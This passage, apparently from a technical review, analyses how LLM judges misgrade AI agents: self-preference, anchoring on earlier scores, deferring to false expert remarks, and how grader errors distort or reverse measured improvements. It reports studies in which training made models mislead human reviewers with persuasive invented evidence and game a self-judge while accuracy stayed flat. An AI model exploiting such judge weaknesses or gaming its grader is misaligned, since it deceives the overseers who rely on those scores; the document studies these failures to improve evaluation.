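| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges still favoured complete answers, preferring the full version in at least 88% of cases when Soumik cut answers to about 40% of their length. Their preference for markdown was also stronger than people's. Two annotators preferred markdown in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97%. Two annotators are too few to settle how much formatting helps readers, but the gap is large.

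*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for other irrelevant features that can mislead judges. A model rewrote the wrong answer in each pair to add a suspected feature, such as novelty, while trying to keep the answer wrong. The feature counted as a bias if the judge then made more mistakes, however small the increase, so some of the recorded biases may be chance results. Across seven small open models, these biases raised the average error rate by 6.9 points. The same kind of test can serve as a routine check on a judge.

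It is less clear how much this matters for single runs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a judge scores one answer on several criteria, one stylistic cue can raise all the scores at once. That would affect scores for agents that write reports or advise customers. It is less of a concern for code, where Li found that adding an unrelated message from the agent had no clear effect on verdicts about patches.

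### Preference for the judge's own or related models

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives the usual explanation for this bias, which is that judges recognise their own text. But recognition may not be necessary. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links the preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Hiding the models' names may therefore not help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and knowing which model wrote an answer did not explain their preference for their own answers.

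A judge may often choose its own model's answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Yang and colleagues compared answers that were roughly equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Answers to the same question counted as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against an equal one, with the pair presented in both orders.

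The measure of bias is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the same judge consistently chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Better judges were not reliably fairer, since six of the eight self-favouring models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time.

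The pairs were only roughly equal, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the permitted gap. The baseline also can't control for every preference. A model that rates long answers highly and also writes them will seem to favour itself, even if it would rate the same answer just as highly coming from another model.

Agent tasks allow a stricter check of whether a judge favors its own model family, because tests or people can establish whether a run succeeded. The comparison should use the same tasks and only runs with the same true outcome. Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own family's failed runs and 20% of other agents' failed runs. Its own family's failures might be harder to spot, so unrelated judges should grade the same runs. If they pass 28% of the first group and 20% of the second, only 2 points of the first judge's 10-point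 gap are specific to that judge.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) made this kind of correction for agents that operate phones. Across six judge setups, a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family's failures, and a GPT-5 mini judge treated its own family's failures no differently from others. In the simplest setup, GPT-5 mini was 11 points more lenient towards its own family's failures, but that estimate is based on 56 failed runs and is only borderline significant.

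*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a clearer difference in customer service. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same τ²-bench conversations on a 7-point scale. Opus 4.8 gave higher scores overall, and the gap between the judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. Differences in the agents' work alone can't explain this, since both judges saw the same conversations. With only two judges, it is hard to tell whether Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. Opus 4.8 still ranked the 25 agent configurations much as the benchmark's own grading did, with a correlation of 0.94. Pass/fail results are more sensitive, because a 0.75-point shift can move an agent across the pass mark.

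Other results on agents vary by judge. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favored their own model families, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. *AgentAbstain* found no sign of this favoritism in its GPT-5.4 judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 52.6%, between two outside judges' scores of 51.2% and 55.2%. Results on web agents are also mixed. A judge can also seem biased against one agent when it is applying a stricter standard to all of them, as GPT-6 Sol may have done with τ-bench's policy.

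Judges seem to show less self-preference on criteria that are easy to verify. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that graded one answer at a time on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed rubrics. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check. It also varied by model. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference.

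### An earlier score in the prompt

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. A judge may see such a number when an agent revises rejected work and the software leaves the old score in the judge's prompt.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and a made-up earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. A judge unaffected by these additions should have given each text the same average score in all three conditions.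 The researchers made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, condition and randomness setting, 192,000 in all.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The average effect was 0.05 points on code reviews, compared with about 0.3 on the other kinds of text.

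It is unclear how the earlier score has this effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 without an earlier score and about 4.4 with one, whether that score was 1 or 3.9. But on one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. The attempt number may also have contributed, because the researchers always included it with the earlier score.

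Seeing an earlier verdict affects the categories a judge assigns as well as its scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 441 messages from a compliance system into three classes, and compared its labels with human ones. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw it. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

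### Someone else's opinion

A false remark about an agent's work can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the work itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could query databases, run code and open files. In one case, an agent had correctly moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge checked the records and passed the run, stating 0.99 confidence in that verdict. The researchers then added a remark that an expert had verified the run as a failure. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows and wrote that the evidence pointed to success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the run, stating 0.70 confidence in the new verdict.

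The full study used four judges and about 980 runs on database, file, web-search, command-line and SWE-bench tasks. The datasets' own checks established the outcome of each run. Each judge graded every run three times without a remark, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the run three more times with a remark that contradicted that verdict, so the remark pointed to the right answer whenever the verdict had been wrong.

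| Judge | Accuracy without remarks | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if remarks contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if remarks contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

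Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without remarks and the least accurate when remarks contradicted its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6's low figure comes partly from the SWE-bench runs, where it changed only 3% of its correct verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 had produced those runs itself, so a preference for its own work may partly explain why it changed so few.

Access to the environment therefore doesn't prevent the bias. The study had no judges without tools, so it can't show whether access reduces the bias. More investigation didn't clearly help either. The two Claude judges gave in more often on runs where they took more steps, while the other two gave in less often. Difficult runs may have led to both more steps and more doubt, so the extra steps may not be why the Claude judges gave in more often.

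Brown and colleagues had three models compare the judge's records with and without the remark to find out what went wrong. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In other cases, judges invented a reason or stopped looking too early. For example, one agent had analysed 12 made-up employee records instead of a company's 300,024 real ones. Without a remark, the judge found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When told that an expert had approved the work, the judge never queried those tables and gave a rating of 95%.

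False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success on every dataset except SWE-bench. Claims worded as coming from a confident expert changed an average of 31% of correct verdicts, compared with 11% for claims worded as coming from a reviewer who admitted to having only skimmed the run. Some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between repeated verdicts.

### What better prompts and procedures achieve

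Soumik compared ways to reduce bias in side-by-side judging. One method judges each pair of answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. Another asks the judge to reason step by step. A combined method does both and adds a rubric. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge matched the reference verdict. MT-Bench contains human preferences between ordinary answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

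| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
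| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |

Judging each pair in both orders lowers scores on LLMBar because every pair has a right answer, so a tie is always wrong. Many of the smaller changes are not statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning weakened Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, but no method reduced the length preference in every judge.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, and that of the other three fell by less than 20% on average. When a judge and an agent come from the same company, Bodhwani and colleagues advise setting the pass mark with the help of a judge from another company. Averaging judges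 may not be enough, since the average of their four judges put the weaker agent first in 27 of 87 close comparisons, the same number as the best single judge.

Warning judges about earlier scores and opinions has had mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, its score on the one summary they tested still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Step-by-step reasoning increased the fall to 0.63. On the compliance messages, the same warning removed the estimated loss of accuracy, though accuracy could still have changed by up to about 5 points either way.

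Brown and colleagues tried a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict. With the instruction, false remarks overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%, and true remarks corrected 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. If a judge is right three quarters of the time and a remark contradicts every verdict, the instruction prevents about 10 errors per 100 runs and loses four or five corrections. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of remark the judge would see, so it may work less well against other kinds.

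Leaving earlier scores and opinions out of the prompt keeps them from biasing the judge. If a reviewer's suspicion might be useful, it is safer to phrase it as a question than as an assertion. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of possible faults. The judge marked 46% to 65% of the faults it had not marked before when a remark asserted that they were present, compared with 22% to 24% when the remark asked it to check for them.

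## How grader errors change a measured improvement

When a grader errs at the same rates on two agent versions, the difference between their scores is smaller than the true difference. If its error rates differ between the versions, the scores can exaggerate an improvement, hide it, or make a decline look like an improvement.

### A formula for the reported difference

The formula from the 200-run example gives an agent's reported success rate, q, from its true rate, p, and the grader's J (TPR − FPR):

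q = FPR + J × p

When a new version replaces the old one and the grader's error rates stay the same, the score changes by J times the true difference between the versions. If the error rates also change, the score changes by an additional amount, δ (delta), which is the new version's score at the new error rates minus the score the same runs would get at the old ones.

reported difference = J(old) × true difference + δ

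δ = (change in TPR) × p(new) + (change in FPR) × (1 − p(new))

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare disease rates in two groups using an imperfect diagnosis. Li, who writes the formula in this form for agent versions, credits the idea to Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977).

How much each error rate affects the score depends on how often the agent succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, a 10-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9 points to the score, while the same rise in the true-positive rate adds only 1. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, these effects are reversed. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, studied medical screening and attributed most of the bias to false positives, especially to differences in their rate between the groups. This fits the formula, because most people who go for screening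 are healthy.

### Equal error rates

Statisticians call error non-differential when its rates are the same in both groups. Then δ is zero and the reported difference is J times the true one. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson pointed out in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968) that as long as each error rate is below 50%, the difference keeps its direction and can only shrink, so an investigator who ignores the errors will at least not overstate it.

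Grader errors make real differences harder to detect. With a J of 0.55, detecting a 4-point gain takes more than three times as many independent runs as it would with a perfect grader. Recording results under the wrong group shrinks the measured difference further. In one example from Gullen and colleagues, a study misdiagnoses 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy and also puts 10% of people in the wrong group, so the reported difference is 64% of the true one.

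*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that grader bias doesn't cancel out when the same grader scores both versions, even with equal error rates. When a version succeeds more often, the grader has more successes to wrongly reject and fewer failures to wrongly accept. With a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.30, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time scores 7.5 points too high, and one that succeeds 54% of the time scores 5.7 points too high, so the comparison understates the 4-point improvement by 1.8 points.

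### Four worked comparisons

The first three rows of this table use the grader from the 200-run example, with the old version at 50%. The last row uses a strict test suite that accepts few failures but rejects a lot of correct work.

| Comparison | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Reported rate | True change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 50% → 54% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 57.5% → 59.7% | +4.0 | +2.2 |
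| Better version, more failures accepted | 50% → 54% | 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 57.5% → 64.3% | +4.0 | +6.8 |
| Worse version, more failures accepted | 50% → 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 57.5% → 61.6% | −2.0 | +4.1 |
| Better version, more successes rejected | 50% → 56% | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.05 | 42.5% → 41.4% | +6.0 | −1.1 |

In the second row, the true gain contributes 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 points, as before. The new version fails in 46% of its runs, and the grader's false acceptance rate is now 10 points higher, which adds another 4.6 points. In the third row, the true loss subtracts 1.1 points, but the extra false acceptances add 5.2.

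The test suite in the last row has the highest J of the four, but its measured change still has the wrong sign. The true gain adds 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points to the measured score, and the extra rejections subtract 5.6. This could happen if the new version wrote correct code in a form that the tests didn't allow for.

### When the sign reverses

A reversal requires δ to have the opposite sign from the true difference and to be larger in size than J(old) times that difference. This is most likely when two versions are close in ability, because the true difference is then small but δ may not be. With the grader above, a five-point fall in the false-positive rate is enough to cancel a 4-point gain. A 20-point gain would still show as a gain even if the grader stopped accepting failures altogether, but it would measure only 2 points. Small differences are common in practice. Half of the 20 pairs of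 successive coding-agent versions that Li studied differed by less than five points on the tests.

Grader errors can also hide large declines. In the third row, the new version's true success rate could fall to 39% before its measured score dropped below the old version's.

More runs make this worse because they reduce the random error without changing δ. With 2,000 independent runs per version, the false 4.1-point improvement has a standard error of about 1.6 points and is statistically significant.

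Taking a majority vote over several verdicts can also increase the bias instead of reducing it, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out. Suppose the judge assesses every run in the third row three times, with independent errors. The false-positive rates fall from 30% and 40% to 21.6% and 35.2%, so the judge becomes more accurate on both versions. But the gap between the two rates grows from 10 points to 13.6, and the worse version now appears 5.6 points better instead of 4.1.

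Even a grader with good overall accuracy can distort a measured improvement. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer matched the reference labels well overall, with an F1 of 91.6 out of 100. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, although each rate comes from fewer than 40 responses. In a separate set of 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, so some of the discrepancy may be that model's error.

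### Tasks on which the versions differ

Developers usually run both versions on the same tasks. Suppose there are 200 tasks and the old version solves 100. The new version solves 24 that the old one failed, and fails 16 that the old one solved. The true gain is eight tasks, or 4 percentage points, and it comes entirely from those 40 tasks. Both versions solve another 84 and fail the remaining 76, so these 160 tasks can't show which version is better.

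Suppose also that the grader's errors depend only on the task and on whether the run succeeded. On the 160 tasks it then treats the two versions alike, and its errors cancel on average. Li shows that what remains is

reported difference = (tasks gained × J on those tasks − tasks lost × J on those tasks) ÷ all tasks

If J is 0.55 on both groups, the formula again gives 2.2 points. But if J is 0.40 on the gained tasks and 0.70 on the lost ones, it gives (24 × 0.40 − 16 × 0.70) ÷ 200, or −0.8 points. The improvement then looks like a decline, even though the grader does not favor either version on any task.

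An average J over all tasks can therefore be misleading. On the web tasks that Li analysed, J averaged 0.55 where two agents had different outcomes and 0.67 where they had the same outcome.

The 160 tasks still add noise. If the grader's errors were independent and occurred at the original rates, it would give the two versions different verdicts on about 53 of these tasks and on about 26 of the 40 tasks that matter. Two thirds of the apparent differences would then be spurious. The real share is probably lower, because Li found that a judge's errors on two agents' runs of the same task tend to coincide.

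### Why error rates change between versions

A new version of an agent may work in a different style, which can change the grader's error rate. When GPT-6 Sol rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful τ-bench conversations, it often cited the benchmark's rule on tool calls and replies. Li found that Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o, and that the judge never cited it when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. If an update made an agent break the rule as often as Claude did, the agent's true-positive rate under this judge would probably fall even if it served customers just as well.

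A judge's true-positive rate, the share of successes it recognises, can change when an agent is updated, even if the agent's name is hidden from the judge. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web runs in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. They caution that length alone may not be the cause. Suppose a judge recognises 85% of short successes and 40% of long ones. If an update raises the share of long runs among an agent's successes from 20% to 50%, the judge's true-positive rate falls from 76% to 62.5%, even though its rates for short and long runs haven't changed.

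Some graders apply a rule first and send unclear cases to a judge. Crayton notes that the share of cases sent to the judge affects the bias. If the rule understates success by 5 points on the runs it handles and the judge overstates it by 10 on the rest, sending 20% of runs to the judge makes the score 2 points too low, and sending 50% makes it 2.5 points too high. A new version of an agent that raised the share from 20% to 50% by phrasing its answers in a way the rule couldn't parse might gain 4.5 points without succeeding more often.

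A new version may also solve different tasks. Suppose a test suite accepts 80% of correct fixes on the 100 tasks that the old version solves. The new version solves those and 12 harder ones, where the suite accepts only 40% of correct fixes. The overall true-positive rate falls to about 76%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the 6-point gain is measured as 2.1 points, compared with 4.5 if the true-positive rate had stayed at 80%. A better agent's remaining failures may also be harder to spot.

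Error rates calculated for a whole version mix these causes. To separate them, Li predicts each version's score from the judge's verdicts on other agents' runs that had the same outcome on the same task. The part of the error this prediction doesn't explain is specific to the agent.

### Choosing a version with the grader

Developers can create this kind of error when they use a grader to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries ten variants of an agent, all of which truly succeed on 50% of runs, and the grader's false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across variants. Half of each variant's runs fail, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning variant will therefore score about 7.7 points above the average, even though it is no better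 than the others.

Real variants usually differ a little in their true success rates. If the standard deviation of those rates were 2 points, the variant that scored highest under a perfect grader would be about 3 points better than average. Under this judge, with the same TPR of 0.85 and an average FPR of 0.30, the highest-scoring variant would be only about 0.7 points better than average but would appear nearly 8 points better.

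Testing the winner on new tasks doesn't reveal that the judge accepts convincing failures if the same judge grades them, because a variant that writes such failures on one set of tasks will probably write them on the next. New tasks do remove the part of a score that came from luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that scored better on a small set of questions with known answers. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

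The two effects can occur together. If each of the ten equally good variants is run 200 times independently, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points to the scores, and the top scorer leads the average by about 9.4 points. On new tasks under the same judge, it keeps about 6.3 points of that lead. A careful team might conclude that the new tasks had removed the luck and confirmed a real improvement, even though the variants are equally good.

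Selection can also happen within a single task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and then judged them. A single solution was 20 percentage points more likely to pass the judge than to pass the real tests. For the solution the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of solutions that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

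### Training against a grader

Training repeats this selection many times and changes the model to produce more of what the grader accepts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same tendency in a self-improving agent, whose optimizer learned to imitate the keywords its judge rewarded because that was easier than making the answers more precise.

Gao and colleagues (2023) showed that with enough optimization against a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure eventually falls.

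Human graders are vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and write short programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. Human reviewers then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program.

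| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' FPR before training | Reviewers' FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain why the rates rose. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. Their faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote. Training had rewarded the models for a similar task, passing the two simplest tests of each problem. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness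 instead, it improved, and the models misled reviewers far less often.

Zhou found a larger effect with a model as judge. A Qwen model answered school maths questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those verdicts. On questions it had not trained on, the share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The apparent improvement came from the judge's false-positive rate, which rose from 65% to 91%.

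Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap is smaller for stronger agents. With reasoning allowed and accuracy at about 84%, the gap after training was under 9 points. The effect also varied between repeats, appearing in three of five attempts when Zhou trained a Gemma model in the same way.

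Switching to another judge after training gave little protection. A Gemma judge that was not used in training accepted 76% of the Qwen model's wrong answers before training and 92% after. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all approved it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

The judge accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers as correct when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. This method suited the maths questions because the judge could solve most of them and software could compare the final numbers exactly. It worked less well on programming, where the judge's own solutions were less dependable. For the solutions chosen from 16 candidates, it cut a larger Qwen judge's gap from 38 points to 23 but widened the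 smallest judge's gap from 59 points to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

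## Grader errors found in real comparisons of agents

A grader's error rates can differ between agents even if none of them was trained against that grader. Li tested this on 35 entries from SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard. All of them ran on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line, so they differed mainly in model, settings and mini-SWE-agent version.

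### Three judges and 35 coding agents

Li drew 250 issues from the benchmark. The agents' success rates on these issues, as measured by the tests, ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Before requesting any verdicts, Li also chose 20 pairs of agents in which one was a successor or variant of the other. Twelve pairs were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and most of the others differed in the settings or the software around the model.

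Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 requests. Li removed it from the main analysis before reading any SWE-bench verdicts. The other three judges each assessed 8,743 patches.

| Judge | Median FPR | Lowest and highest FPR | Median share of successes rejected | Correlation of false acceptance with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
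| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

The judge accepted 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's, so a team cannot apply a single false-positive rate to every agent. The extreme rates are imprecise for the strongest agents, because the best of them failed only 56 issues.

### Better agents' failures are harder to spot

The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from better agents. Better agents fail on different issues than weaker ones, so Li compared each agent's failed patches only with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The agents whose failures a judge accepted unusually often tended to be the ones that passed the tests most often. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.82 over the three judges (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated).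 The judges accepted failures from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half.

As the agents improved, the judges also recognised successes more often, but false acceptances rose faster, so the judges became worse at telling success from failure.

Li doesn't claim that capability causes the errors. The judges accepted a failed patch 38 to 48 points less often when every other agent had solved the issue than when none had. Li had predicted the opposite, reasoning that if strong agents' failures are near misses, judges should be most easily fooled on issues that many other agents solved. On web tasks, judges did accept failures more often when other agents had solved the task, so the results don't support a general rule.

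After finishing the main study, Li repeated the capability analysis on eight public configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent. The correlation averaged 0.94, and the judges accepted failures from the best four configurations 18 to 28 points more often than from the other four. The pattern is not limited to mini-SWE-agent. However, the follow-up used the same issues, tests and judges, so a fault in any of them would affect both results. It also didn't include pairs of successive versions, so it didn't test release decisions.

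### Whether the tests were at fault

Tests reject some correct patches, so some of these false acceptances may be correct verdicts. In a blind re-examination, GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 23.4% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted and 49.1% of the passing patches that most had rejected. In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, it flagged the tests as possibly requiring details that the issue didn't specify.

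Li found no sign that wrong labels were more common among stronger agents' failures, as they would have to be to explain the capability pattern. The share of an agent's judge-accepted failures that GPT-5.5 disputed had a correlation of −0.003 with the agent's success rate. Li also recalculated the false-positive rates, using GPT-5.5's dispute rates to estimate how often the test labels were wrong. The average rates fell by 2 to 4 points, and their correlation with success rates barely changed, with the largest change being from 0.85 to 0.81 for GPT-5 mini.

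These checks can't rule out the objection. GPT-5.5 reviewed at most five judge-accepted failures per agent. Because there were so few, Li's recalculation pulled each agent's dispute rate about halfway towards the average for all agents, which would have hidden part of any real difference between them. Li has prepared the sampled patches for two human reviewers, but nobody has labelled them yet. METR also found weak evidence of slower progress under maintainer review, which suggests that the tests may be too lenient on newer models.

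### Upgrades that the tests could not confirm

Li used three judges to compare 20 pairs and detected differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In simulations of a judge whose errors depended only on the issue and the outcome, about 1% of comparisons showed such an error. Most of the new versions were better than the old ones, so the judges' leniency towards better agents' failures usually favoured the new version. Differential error added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's measured lead, while the judges' poor ability to tell success from failure subtracted 4.0 points, so the measured improvements were 2.8 points too large on average.

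To see what a team would have decided, Li classified a new version as better or worse if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and the result as inconclusive otherwise. Using the judges' results instead of the tests' changed the decision in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In three, the tests showed an improvement but the judge's results did not. In the other eight, the judge's results showed an improvement but the tests were inconclusive.

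The new versions may still have been better in those eight cases. In six, the new version passed more tests, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The other two cases involve the same pair, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a higher effort setting and newer agent software. By the tests, it fixed 178 issues before the change and 177 after, gaining 18 and losing 19. GPT-5 mini accepted 20 more patches from the new version, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 24 more. The interval for the difference in test results ran from −5.2 to +4.4 points, so the new version could be slightly better, but the graders' gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points are hard to reconcile with that interval.

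All three judges also overstated the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. They put it at 10 to 16 points, while the tests measured 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9.

The judges made 11 wrong decisions, fewer than their 32 detectable errors might suggest. A simulated judge with no differential error would have done worse, disagreeing with the tests in about a third of comparisons, because it would have shrunk many real improvements until they were no longer significant. The real judges' leniency towards better agents offset some of that shrinkage. Such leniency helps a team whose new version really is better, but it doesn't replace accuracy, as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case shows. The study couldn't be used to measure how often judges approve a harmful update, since the tests found no significant decline in any of the 20 pairs.

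A majority vote of the judges still had detectable differential error in 11 of the 20 pairs, and its average error in the measured difference was 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for single judges. Claude Opus 5.5's partial results don't suggest that it would have done better. On the patches that all four judges assessed, its decisions differed from the tests' in six of the 20 pairs, while the other three judges' decisions differed in five, three and three.

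### A nine-point lead reversed

In Li's customer-service comparison, one judge, GPT-6 Sol, confidently chose the wrong agent, at least by the benchmark's own standard. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each attempted 155 τ-bench tasks four times. On the retail tasks, the database check passed 71.1% of Claude's conversations and 62.0% of GPT-4o's. Three other judges agreed that Claude was better, although they put its lead at 11.3 to 21.1 points, compared with 9.0 under the database check. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

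GPT-6 Sol often criticized Claude for calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the database check ignores. All of Claude's conversations contained such a turn, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. In one case, the judge wrote that Claude had authenticated the customer, obtained confirmation and made all three requested changes correctly, but failed the conversation because Claude had combined messages with tool calls.

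Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's 391 successful conversations (90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's 348 (68%). About 111 of the Claude rejections cited the rule against mixed turns. Without them, Claude's rejection rate would have been 61%, lower than GPT-4o's, so the rule is enough to account for the difference. But Li found the citations by keyword, and the judge might have rejected some of these conversations for another reason.

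The other three judges erred in Claude's favour, accepting its failed conversations 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. On the airline tasks, the agents' scores from the database check differed by only 2.1 points, too little to rank them, but the judge Claude Opus 5.5 scored GPT-4o 12.2 points lower than Claude.

Combining the four judges worked better here than on SWE-bench because their errors ran in opposite directions. When Li required three of the four to accept a conversation, the measured retail difference came within 0.5 points of the database's. When only two had to accept, Claude's lead was exaggerated by 8.3 points. A team without reference labels could not have known which rule to choose.

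### Which grader was right

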